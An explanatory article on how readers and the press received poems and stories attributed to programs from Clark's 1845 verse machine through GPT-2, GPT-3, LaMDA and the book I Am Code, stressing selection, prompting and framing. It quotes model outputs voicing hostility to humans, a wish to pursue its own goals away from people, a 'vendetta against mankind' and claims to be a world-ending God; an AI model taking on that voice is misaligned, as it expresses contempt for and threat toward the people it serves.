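# How the public has received poems and stories written by language models

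## How does a language model write a poem, and why has verse been used to test machines?

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Since 2019 people have used such programs to produce poems and stories. The journalists, novelists, poets and AI companies who presented these texts have often called them eerily, astonishingly or disturbingly human. Many other readers have found pastiche or signs of human editing in the same texts.

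The argument over machine-written verse is older than language models. In 1845, a clockwork cabinet in London produced Latin verse for paying visitors, and in 1949 a British neurosurgeon said he would not equate a machine with a brain until a machine could write a sonnet out of its own feelings. How much weight to give a startling poem depends a good deal on how the program produced it and what the people around the program did, so this section explains the mechanism first.

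### From prompt to line

A person first gives the model a prompt, which is text for it to continue or answer. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a probability for every token it could add next, usually tens of thousands or more.

Suppose the prompt ends with "The moon hung over the". The probabilities below are invented, and a real model would spread them over far more than four words.

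| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| town | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| orchard | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| invoice | 1% | 5% | 12% |

The middle column shows the model's unadjusted probabilities. Software draws one word at random according to such probabilities, so "water" has a 50% chance of being picked and "invoice" has a 5% chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier words. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability, and the lead of "water" over "orchard" grows from about three to one to eleven to one. At 2, it means taking square roots, and the lead shrinks to less than two to one. Near zero, the program picks "water" practically every time.

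The model then adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer version. If the word drawn was "orchard", words like "wall" and "ladder" become more probable later in the poem, which develops differently than it would have after "water". This continues until the model produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

A program that writes one token at a time can still take account of more than the next token. Each calculation takes in all the text so far, including the stanza's layout and the word that ended the line before last. If that word was "stone", then "alone" can get a high probability at the end of the current line, even though nobody wrote a rule about rhyme.

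Because of the random draw, the same prompt gives a different poem on each run. This allows for selection, in which a person chooses which of many machine outputs to publish. Suppose one output in twenty is good enough to startle a reader (again an invented figure). A single attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a startling poem, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred attempts have a 99% chance. Someone who sees only the published poem can't tell how many attempts were made.

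Two kinds of model appear in coverage of machine writing. A base model is trained only to continue text. If it is given the sentence "Write a poem about a bridge", it may well continue with "Write a poem about a river", because such lines often appear in lists of classroom exercises. To get a poem from it, a person supplies the beginning of one, such as a title, a poet's name or an opening line. Developers train a chat model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow requests and converse. It responds to the same sentence with a poem about a bridge, but the extra training also changed how the poems sound.

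Whoever presents the result also frames it, by choosing words, comparisons and context that suggest how a reader should understand it. "The program confessed its loneliness" and "the program continued a prompt about loneliness" could describe the same output, but they would give a reader quite different ideas of what had happened. The first description is also an example of anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating something that is not human as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. People did this before language models existed, and much simpler things can prompt it.

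### ELIZA and the reader's share of the work

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program that held typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how it worked. The program searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template linked to that keyword, and inserted some of the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", drop the opening words and return "What makes you think I hate you". It copied "hate" without examining it and would have treated any other verb the same way. When it found no keyword, it typed a content-free remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

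Weizenbaum made the program imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the patient lead and mostly repeats the patient's words. He chose this setting because it is one of the few in which a speaker can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as do the background knowledge and insight that the patient credits to the therapist. He called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

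People tend to credit simple programs with understanding, which is now known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* retells his story of the secretary who began trying the program and then asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

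This evidence is rather thin. The phrase "some subjects" gives no number, and Weizenbaum told the anecdote about the secretary later. He did have a good idea of which experiments would settle the matter. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a passage from the original article in which Weizenbaum asked what part the initial instruction to the subject plays, and what people come to believe about the machine if they are told at the start that they are talking to one. He never ran those experiments. Half a century later, psychologists tested similar questions by telling readers, truly or falsely, that an AI had written the poem they were reading.

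Shrager thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines. He cites the title of the ELIZA article, which calls the program a means "For the Study of Natural Language Communication", an outline of proposed experiments in Weizenbaum's archive, and Weizenbaum's 1962 article about a board-game program, titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent". In the 1962 article, Weizenbaum proposed, with some sarcasm, that the builder of an artificially intelligent program could measure success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. Smithsonian magazine instead says that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a technical demonstration and was surprised by people's reactions. The title and the outline favour Shrager's account, though Weizenbaum could have set out to study people's reactions and still been shocked by them.

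There is a more useful disagreement underneath, about what kind of thing the effect is. Weizenbaum came to speak of delusion. Shrager describes ordinary interpretation, the assigning of meaning to experience that people do all day long and could not function without. For poems Shrager's account seems the better fit. A reader who finds grief in a poem is reading it properly, whoever or whatever produced it, and goes wrong only by inferring a griever. (Shrager also puts language models in ELIZA's family. His claim that they lose the thread once the conversation turns is out of date, and whether they represent meaning is still a live dispute.)

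Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". That may have been optimistic, because ELIZA also fooled graduate students who had watched him build it, according to an essay on machine poetry in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine.

Weizenbaum's own article gave readers a sample conversation with ELIZA, and he also published the script behind it. In 2021, Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found the program's source code among Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts that they also found many conversations nobody had seen before, a good number of which Weizenbaum had edited by hand. This material is a reason to ask what was left unpublished whenever a machine's text is published, though it doesn't prove that Weizenbaum altered the conversation he printed.

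### Jefferson's sonnet

Poetry entered the argument about machine minds before ELIZA, through a sceptic. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, addressed the Royal College of Surgeons on "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, quotes the passage that made the lecture famous. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine had produced a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", and not by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that the work was its own. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though he thought it would be easy to build one that signalled such feelings.

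Even an excellent sonnet would therefore not have satisfied Jefferson by itself, because his condition concerns what caused the poem, and readers can't see that on the page. His phrase "the chance fall of symbols" describes the weighted draw in the table above fairly well, but it leaves out the important fact that training on human writing sets the weights. Whether that fact is enough to overcome his objection is part of the later argument over whether he was right.

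*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes the press coverage that followed the lecture. *The Times* reported it within a day, on 10 June, under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man". On 11 June it printed a response from the mathematician Alan Turing, who worked at the same university as the lecturer. Turing doubted that even sonnets could be ruled out for machines, though he said the comparison was a little unfair because the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine.

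Until then, Turing's preferred test of machine intelligence had been chess. In a 1948 report he had called learning languages the most impressive field to try, but had set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. In October 1949 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test at a Manchester seminar, arguing that a machine can do anything whose rules people can specify. Around Christmas Turing read Jefferson's lecture and marked a passage about Descartes, who held that a parrot repeats words without ever using them to express its own thoughts. Gonçalves concludes that Turing included conversation in his famous test as a concession to Polanyi and Jefferson. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) uses the same history to argue against the complaint that Turing arbitrarily favoured human conversation as the mark of intelligence.

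Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. The question becomes how well a machine can do in the place of one of them. In an early example, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The player declines, claiming to have never been able to write poetry, then takes about thirty seconds to answer an addition problem and gets it wrong by a hundred. Writing a sonnet was never a condition for passing Turing's test, despite what later headlines suggested, because the aim is to answer as a person would, and a person might refuse.

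Later in the article Turing replied to Jefferson that if only felt emotion counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of another person. This is solipsism, the position that one can be certain of no mind except one's own, and Turing observed that people avoid endless argument about it through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He did not believe Jefferson wanted to be a solipsist, so he offered him the viva voce, an oral examination already used to find out whether a person understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

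In Turing's imagined examination, the candidate is a machine whose sonnet begins with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr Pickwick, the hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing thought that if a machine's answers were this satisfactory and sustained, Jefferson would no longer call them "an easy contrivance", which he took to mean tricks such as playing a recording of somebody reading a sonnet. He did not deny that there is a mystery about consciousness,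 but he doubted that it had to be solved before asking whether machines can think.

Turing's reply answers the charge of parroting well, but it is weaker on the demand for feeling, which Turing asks Jefferson to give up rather than meeting it. The reply also takes its evidence from questioning the machine about the poem, rather than from the poem itself. This matters for nearly everything written since about machine verse, because someone who comes across a poem in a newspaper has only the text and can't question whoever or whatever wrote it.

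### Why verse carries so much weight

Verse has been used to test machines partly because people keep changing the standard for machine intelligence. Dan Rockmore, a professor at Dartmouth, wrote in *The New Yorker* that the history of intelligent machines "is one of moving goalposts", and that the next demand is often for something strongly tied to emotion. A robot that cleans up crumbs is less impressive, or less scary, than one that can move people emotionally. Poetry suits such a test because it seems deeply human, yet many of its forms come close to calculation.

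Crosthwaite looks further back, to the Romantic idea of literature as the expression of a unique inner self. Between 1768 and 1844, as that idea took hold, European craftsmen built clockwork figures that sat at desks and wrote signatures or short poems with a quill. The texts were fixed in advance, in some figures by how a wheel or a series of cams was set. Even so, Crosthwaite finds that the most sober witnesses at public displays admitted to at least a brief illusion that the figures were creating spontaneously. He quotes the scholar Christopher Keep, who says an automaton's ability to write suggests "the presence not of a program but of a person".

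Verse is also easier for a machine than it looks. People admire strict metre because it is hard for people to write. John Clark, who built the cabinet that London saw in 1845, noticed that the rules of Latin hexameter act as "fetters" on a human writer but have the opposite effect on a machine, since its builder can work out from the fixed pattern exactly which words will fit. Readers of poetry are also forgiving. They expect gaps and odd leaps and try to make something of them, so a nonsensical line that would be an error in an invoice may pass for an image in a poem. Weizenbaum's patient gave the same sort of help by supplying a reason for the question about boats.

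### The Latin Verse Machine

Clark was a printer and inventor from Somerset who spent thirteen years on the device he called the Eureka. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) describes its exhibition at the Egyptian Hall in Piccadilly, where admission cost a shilling. Pulling a lever started the clockwork, the machine played the National Anthem, and a line of Latin appeared letter by letter in a row of small windows. One line translates roughly as "wicked words at home connect evil crimes".

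The machine contained six drums, one for each word of the line. Wires stuck out from each drum, and the length of each wire stood for a letter. Forty-seven wooden staves with the alphabet painted down them dropped until they hit the wires, and the height at which a stave stopped determined which letter showed. Between lines, a mechanism spun each drum to a new, unpredictable position. The words always came in the same order: adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun, adjective. Clark had picked every word to fit its place in the metre, and he copied some from a 1677 booklet that taught schoolboys to make Latin verses from tables. The drums held 15, 16, 16, 18, 19 and 20 different words, which gives 26,265,600 possible lines.

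Sharples notes that the slow fall of the staves gave the audience the impression that the machine was making up new words, when it was choosing from a fixed stock. Clark insisted that composing from separate letters was the whole principle and that the display was not merely for effect. He also wrote that the verse "is conceived in the mind of the machine", adding "if the expression be allowable", but a little further on he denied that the device had any volition, intention or consciousness.

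Visitors disagreed about what they had seen. P. A. Nuttall wrote to *The Athenaeum*, a literary magazine, that the Eureka was "little better than a mere puzzle". He said a schoolboy could get the same result by writing Latin words on slips of paper, sorting them into six piles and drawing one from each. He was right about the output. *Punch* joked that Eton, Harrow and Rugby had ordered double-barrelled models, and opponents of Latin verse-writing in schools found the machine useful because it made the exercise itself look mechanical. *The Illustrated London News* ran a factual description, mostly copied word for word from a booklet that Clark had printed in 1837.

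### Strachey's love letters

Christopher Strachey used the computer at the University of Manchester for a similar joke in 1952, though one historian dates it to 1953. His program printed a salutation, produced five sentences from two patterns and signed off as "M. U. C.", for Manchester University Computer. One pattern ran "You are my", then an adjective and a noun. The other ran "My", a noun, an adverb and a verb, then "your" and another noun, with room for an adjective before each noun. The program chose between the patterns at random and took its words from lists that Strachey had compiled from *Roget's Thesaurus*. A surviving letter contains the sentence "My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish."

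Strachey's program uses Clark's method with a looser grammar, and its letters are funny because they almost work. Many of Strachey's colleagues thought the program silly, but it greatly amused Turing, who was working with him at the time. Strachey made no large claims for the letters. In a 1954 magazine article, he presented them as an example of how "a rather simple trick" can give the illusion that a computer is thinking. Scholars made larger claims decades later, and some read the program as a parody of conventional romance by a gay man who could not write openly about his own. They may well be right, but their reading is about Strachey, not the computer.

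### Racter

The human contribution was harder to see in *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of poems and prose credited to Racter, a program for an early desktop computer. According to The Walrus, Racter, short for raconteur, could conjugate verbs, match adjectives to nouns and tell singular from plural. It used a vocabulary of several thousand words to form sentences that were grammatical but random in content. In the best-known passage, the speaker says "I need electricity", ranks it above lamb, pork and cucumber, and wants it "for my dreams".

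Reviewers agreed that they had seen nothing like the book but disagreed about whether it was any good. One called it "metaphysical poetry as interpreted by William Burroughs and William Blake", and added some much less flattering names to the comparison. Another likened it to a coffeehouse philosopher who had once known a great deal but whose mind had since wandered. The book gained a cult following, and its mystique grew as copies became scarce. Later the poet Christian Bök read it as an obituary for the classic poet and wondered whether literature needed human writers at all.

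Bök's conclusion depends heavily on the program having done the writing, which an essay in The Walrus gives reason to doubt. Racter's developers went through the copious output and published the most striking results. The essay also compares the underlying method to filling in blanks, which means that people had supplied both the sentence structures and the words to go in them. The electricity passage is a poor guide to what the program usually produced, because a computer longing for electricity is the sort of line that a person sorting through printouts would keep. Anyone wanting to judge the program rather than the book would need to see an average page and the patterns behind it.

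The machine's output affected even its developers, who had written the rules that produced it. In a passage the essay quotes, they recalled staring at each other because a device performing arithmetic "had just addressed us in our own language".

Each of these cases involves a striking piece of text and a dispute over what it proves. The makers did not always keep quiet about how the text was produced. Clark sold tickets to lectures on his machine and printed 22 pages about it, and Strachey explained his trick in a magazine. Racter's readers, however, saw a finished book without the discarded pages. Explanations also did not always circulate with the text, and by 1850 *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal* was confusing Clark's cabinet with a different machine that imitated the human voice. Language models were harder to explain because nobody had chosen their words or written out their sentence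 patterns, and their discarded pages were as easy to leave out as Racter's had been in 1984.

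## How did the press present poems and stories by early language models, and what did it leave out?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced a language model called GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that the model's samples "feel close to human quality" for a page or more. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only a much smaller version, though it said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

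Many news articles picked up the same GPT-2 sample, a piece of fiction. A person wrote the opening, in which scientists discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news report in which the unicorns have four horns each and an invented Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz investigates. Cockburn (2019) reported in The Independent article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the software took ten attempts to produce the continuation.

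OpenAI had been fairly frank about the model's failures and how it chose the samples. It wrote that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that the model succeeded about half the time on subjects the web discusses a lot, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It listed failures, including repetitive text and descriptions of fires burning under water. In a footnote, it admitted that staff had "hand-chosen" the published samples, though they thought these were not too unrepresentative.

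The Independent's headline "Too dangerous to release" was a paraphrase and doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. *Ovid's Unicorns*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, quotes two other headlines. Metro described an AI "so powerful that it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity", and CNET had "Our text generator is so good it's scary". Both treat the quality of the writing as the danger. They leave out OpenAI's stated worry, which was about cheap, plausible text in large quantities. A program can produce such text without writing especially well.

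Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risk to improve its reputation. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the company could have handled the release much better and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them.

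OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discussing misuse online. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, attributed that discussion to the media attention after the first announcement.

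### Gwern Branwen counts his rejects

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was 116 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had spent a year generating verse with GPT-2, got access to GPT-3 that June and published a very long page of poems, parodies and dialogues. He called the samples "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful", and wrote that chatting with the model "feels uncannily like chatting with a human".

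He also reported how many outputs he read for each one worth showing: a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five, perhaps as few as three, with GPT-3. Hardly anyone else who published machine verse in these years gave such a figure. These are one enthusiast's estimates, based on his own taste, and they apply only "once the prompt is dialed in", so they exclude whatever he threw away while adjusting the prompt.

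One of his headings reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He meant it as a warning to people who tried one bad prompt and concluded that the model was stupid, and it also applies to reading machine poems. A model's best output is fair evidence of what it can do, however many failures came before it, but is close to useless as evidence of what it usually does. Most of the coverage described below showed the best output and let readers infer from it what the model usually did.

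### The Guardian's robot

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, interviewed the people behind it. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the paper's US opinion editor, had read a bedtime story written by an AI and wanted a column written the same way. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran GPT-3 for her. He had earlier got a fake blog post by GPT-3 to the top of the website Hacker News to show that the model could fool people.

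The prompt was to write an op-ed of around 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and it included a first-person introduction. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan assembled the column from the parts she found most thought-provoking. An editors' note under the article disclosed the prompt and the eight drafts. RMIT, an Australian university, quoted the editors' admission in the note that staff had "cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged the order of them in some places".

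The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) came out the same day. It complained that The Guardian had published neither its edits nor the eight originals in full, so nobody could tell whether the model or the editors deserved the credit. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the method to pasting together lines from a few dozen spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*.

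Fontanella-Khan defended splicing the essays by saying that editors do the same with human writers. She had considered running one essay whole, but thought readers would miss the model's range, from "really cheeky" to "really earnest", and that eight essays would be too many. Splicing is a reasonable way to edit a column but a poor way to demonstrate a model, because it gives an editor far more choice than picking one essay does. An editor who runs one essay whole chooses among eight texts. If each draft divides into ten interchangeable passages, an editor who takes the best version of each is choosing among 8^10 texts, or about a billion. Real drafts don't divide so neatly, but the column could easily have been better than anything GPT-3 wrote in one go.

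Two journalists attributed words from the human-written introduction to GPT-3. According to Tobitt, the introduction included the words "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI*, whose full headline ended "And We're Terrified", quoted those words as GPT-3's argument. In 2021, Laura Smith wrote in California Magazine about what "the robotic author explained to readers", and her quotation includes a sentence about Stephen Hawking that also came from the prompt.

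The column got more than 46,000 shares. Charlie Beckett, who runs a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, thought it was reasonable journalism but found it odd that the paper didn't explain the human role until the end. He counted "more human than robot errors".

### Writers who marked their share

Vauhini Vara's essay "Ghosts", which The Believer published in August 2021, shows that the press could have presented a model's writing more clearly. Vara, a journalist and novelist, had never managed to write about her sister's death from cancer. She gave GPT-3 one sentence about the diagnosis, and it continued with a story in which the sister recovers. She then repeated this with longer and more truthful openings until she had nine versions. The essay prints her sentences in bold and the model's in ordinary type. According to the introduction, she and her editor only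 added some paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories.

The model wrote the passage that readers remember best. The sisters are driving home from a beach, and when they stop at a red light, one takes the hand that the other is now writing with. Vara had not supplied this scene. Readers can be moved by it and also see from the bold type, which marks Vara's words, how much she had written about her real grief for the model to continue. Bold type shows who wrote which words, but not how many continuations a writer rejected.

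The British poet Sam Riviere disclosed less. An author's note in his collection *Conflicted Copy* says that he composed the book with GPT-2 between December 2020 and January 2021. "All we get is an author's note", wrote Prospect's critic, who had to work out what the poems' contradictions had to do with the machine. But the note was part of the book and credited the program as a tool.

### LaMDA's interview

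In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that today's large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and other researchers mocked him. Four months later Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the conversational model LaMDA for safety, declared it sentient. Daily Maverick's *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, an extract from a 2023 book of machine poetry, reports that he thought the model might have a soul and deserve rights. Google said there was no evidence for his claims and fired him after he went public.

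The evidence that reached the public was an "interview" with LaMDA, posted by Lemoine, that he and a colleague had joined together from several chat sessions. They said they had edited their own prompts for readability but never the model's replies. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient and asks if that's true, and LaMDA agrees. Later he asks it for a fable about itself with animal characters and gets one about a wise old owl who protects the forest from a monster.

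Turing had recommended questioning a machine about its sonnet. His imaginary examiner kept trying to catch the candidate out, but Lemoine asked LaMDA a leading question about its sentience. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to agree with such a question, whether or not it is sentient. In a fairer test, Lemoine would also have asked LaMDA to confirm that it was not sentient, or that it was a squirrel, to see whether it agreed as readily.

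### Marvel, threat, confession, trick

By this time, the press was describing these works in a few recurring ways. Vice, for instance, had run the headline "This Mystical Book Was Co-Authored by a Disturbingly Realistic AI" about *Pharmako-AI*, which K Allado-McDowell wrote with GPT-3. Gwern's *‘poetry by AI’ directory* lists the headline. The table groups some of the wording by the reading it suggests.

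| Frame | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Marvel | "close to human quality" | OpenAI |
| Marvel | "uncannily like chatting with a human" | Gwern |
| Marvel | "astoundingly human-like" | The Walrus |
| Marvel and threat | "disturbingly realistic" | Vice, in Gwern's directory |
| Threat | "too dangerous to release" | Cockburn |
| Threat | "so good it's scary" | CNET, in Linklaters |
| Threat | "And We're Terrified" | Junkee |
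| Confession | "A robot wrote this entire article" | The Guardian, in The Next Web |
| Confession | "the robotic author explained to readers" | Smith |
| Trick | "an absolute joke" | Daniel Leufer, in The Next Web |
| Trick | "language on autopilot" | The Walrus |

(Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, was talking about The Guardian's way of presenting GPT-3, not about the model.)

The Walrus appears twice because its essay first acknowledges GPT-3's abilities and then argues that they amount to very little. The phrase "astoundingly human-like" covers recipes and actuarial reports as well as verse, and the essay later calls the output "a shell of hyperactivity with nothing inside". Quoting the first phrase as praise for the model's poetry therefore misrepresents the essay.

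"Disturbingly" is praise for the text's realism and also a cue to feel uneasy, but it doesn't identify anything to be uneasy about. Some people who worked closely with the models also described feeling uneasy, so the word wasn't only a headline writer's habit. The poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram, in a passage quoted in Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*, wrote that GPT-2's replies felt as if "the machine had read your horoscope or your diary". The horoscope is a good comparison because its reader also fills in the details that make it seem personal.

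Confession is the most demanding of the four frames because the reader has to accept that the word "I" refers to the program, whereas the other frames describe a text. Sceptics tended to merge two complaints, that the writing was bad and that nobody was behind it, although either could be true without the other. Writers using any of the four frames could leave out the prompts and the rejected outputs. The Walrus knew that Racter's developers had picked their best pages, but it quoted GPT-3's ending for Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" and a couple of lines in the manner of Wallace Stevens without saying how many attempts had been made. Publishers evidently thought the wording of these frames could sell a book, but experiments would have to test whether it changes what readers believe about machines.

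### *I Am Code*: from Philip Larkin to "its own voice"

At a wedding in early 2022, Dan Selsam, a computer scientist at OpenAI, showed three friends a model that wrote poems on request. The friends were Brent Katz, a journalist, Simon Rich, a humorist, and the groom, Josh Morgenthau, who runs a farm. They asked for a poem about robots and computers in the style of Philip Larkin, and the result was so like his work that they searched the web for the original.

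Rich told the story that June in The New Yorker, in "The New Poem-Making Machinery". A passage excerpted on a blog (Althouse, 2022) describes the idea that led to the later book. The friends had begun to see the program "as an artist in its own right" and wondered why it shouldn't write "in its own voice", simply as code-davinci-002.

Code-davinci-002 was the product name of a model that OpenAI offered for completing computer code. It was a base model that had also learned from ordinary text, and nobody had trained it to be polite. The credits under Rich's article list a second model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. So even the first published selection of the "voice" may have come from two models.

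To get an imitation, the friends used a prompt such as "Here is a Philip Larkin poem about cryptocurrency". To get the model's own voice, they used "Here is a poem by code-davinci-002 about itself and its desires". The two prompts differ only in the name and the subject. In both cases a base model continues a document that introduces a poem, and it draws on whatever people have written about that sort of author, which means poems and criticism for Larkin and a century of science fiction for an AI with desires.

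Rich's article allows a small comparison, apparently by accident, because it prints two poems from that same prompt about desires. In one, the speaker wants to be left alone to pursue its own goals, away from "humans and their petty concerns". In the other, it wants to do its job and be loved. The speaker of another "own voice" poem in the selection is grateful for the blue sky.

Rich was open about how the poems were made. He put the prompts in bold, said the group had chosen the poems but not altered a word, and estimated that about ninety per cent of the output was "boring, repetitive, or plagiarized". He considered that acceptable because the model produced sixty poems a minute.

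### The poems turn dark

*2024/070*, a reader's review (tamaranth, 2024), quotes the book's editors on why they gave up imitations: "There was something missing from these AI poems: the poets." Selsam had loved the imitations and framed one in his office. He withdrew when his friends began to call the model an author, telling them that many people in the industry thought it extremely important for AI to count as merely a tool.

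By August 2022 Morgenthau was reading hundreds of poems a day, some of which frightened him. In the Daily Maverick extract, which he narrates, the model is asked for a poem about how it feels about humans. The poem opens with "they forgot about me", repeats "my creator is dead" nine times and ends with "HELP ME" eight times. In September 2023 the New York Post ran *First ever AI-written poetry anthology is bleak and alarming*, which adds verses calling humans "disgusting, brutal and toxic", and a poem about hiding loneliness entirely in binary code. The editors compared reading the poems to "biting into a very realistic plastic apple".

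The repetition has a technical explanation, though it can read as despair when a poem is presented as the work of a lonely machine. According to Hachette Book Group's *I Am Code* (2023), the editors almost always set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 256 tokens. In the invented example of the moon hanging over the water, a temperature of 0.7 would raise "water" from 50% to about 59% and cut "invoice" from 5% to about 2%. Once a line has appeared two or three times, the most likely next line is often the same line again, and a low temperature makes the model less likely to produce a different one. OpenAI had listed repetitive text among GPT-2's failures in 2019.

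The New York Post's most alarming example benefits from being trimmed. Asked for a "cheerful, upbeat poem" about humans, the model wrote one whose speaker thinks it is a God with the power to end the world. The newspaper quoted three lines. The editors' fuller version says much the same thing several more times, then repeats "I am the God" over and over.

### What the editors did, and what the publisher sold

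In the fall of 2022 the friends decided to treat the model as an author and themselves as its editors. They would not trim, combine or rewrite any poem, but they would give feedback. At first they told the model what they liked and encouraged it to write on themes that intrigued them. Later they only told it which poems they liked best and asked for more like those, which they considered more hands-off.

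The editors chose poems for the book and also put their favorites in the prompt, which is the only way to tell a base model anything. A prompt full of favorite poems probably acts as a strong instruction to write another like them. Gwern had written of GPT-3 that the more examples a prompt holds, "the more the prompt is like training the model". If the favorites were bleak, the model would have continued a bleak collection, and each new favorite could have made the next batch bleaker.

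The Mary Sue's *Hachette Book Group Chooses To Publish AI-Generated Poetry Book* reported that the book's editors read through 10,000 poems in a year, and the New York Post gave a similar figure. Gizmodo's *Listen to Werner Herzog Read a Book of AI Poetry* said "hundreds" over ten months, which can't be right if Morgenthau was reading hundreds a day. The book prints 87 poems, or roughly one in 115 if the 10,000 figure is right.

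*I Am Code: An Artificial Intelligence Speaks* went on sale in the United States in August 2023, with code-davinci-002 named as the author. Hachette called it "startling, disturbing, and oddly moving" and an "autobiographical thriller written in verse by an AI itself". Its blurb includes the model's own summary of the chapters, which runs from the narrator's birth through a "vendetta against mankind" to an attempt at peace. Audible's description opened with "I have developed my own voice", followed by Rich's remark that he worried less about AI taking his job than about "AI wanting to kill me". Agence Eliane Benisti pitched the book to foreign publishers as "the AI's autobiography in verse". The German director Werner Herzog read the poems for the audiobook and said it was self-evident from the text that he was the only choice.

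The press presented early language models' poems and stories as marvels, threats and confessions, often all in one sentence. A joke author biography that ends "This is its first book" also includes the temperature setting.

Reporters mostly repeated the publisher's presentation of the book. *Werner Herzog is voicing a poetry collection written entirely by an AI* (Mahirova, 2023) was based on a press release. The New York Post's "first ever" claim was wrong, since Racter's book came out in 1984. Gizmodo did ask whether "editor" was the right word for people who had prompted the poems. The Mary Sue attacked Hachette for spending money on a machine while human poets struggled to get published, but it too accepted that the machine had written the book.

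### The case for taking the poems seriously

The editors' account is more careful than the marketing. They pointed out that they had changed nothing and that, working separately, they had found similar themes, including the speaker's misery at being an AI that cannot love or experience a sunset and its mixed feelings about its makers. The grim tone came back even when they asked for something cheerful. Morgenthau wrote that one can move the goalposts only so many times "before you run out of field", and the editors believed that skeptics kept doing this with the standard for machine minds.

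He took the poems to Selmer Bringsjord, a longtime skeptic who had proposed a "Lovelace Test", under which a machine must create something truly original. Bringsjord said that a sound judgment would require time with the model and knowledge of how people had prompted and trained it. Despite his skepticism, and without that information, he called the poems "really phenomenal" and allowed that they might be close to passing the test.

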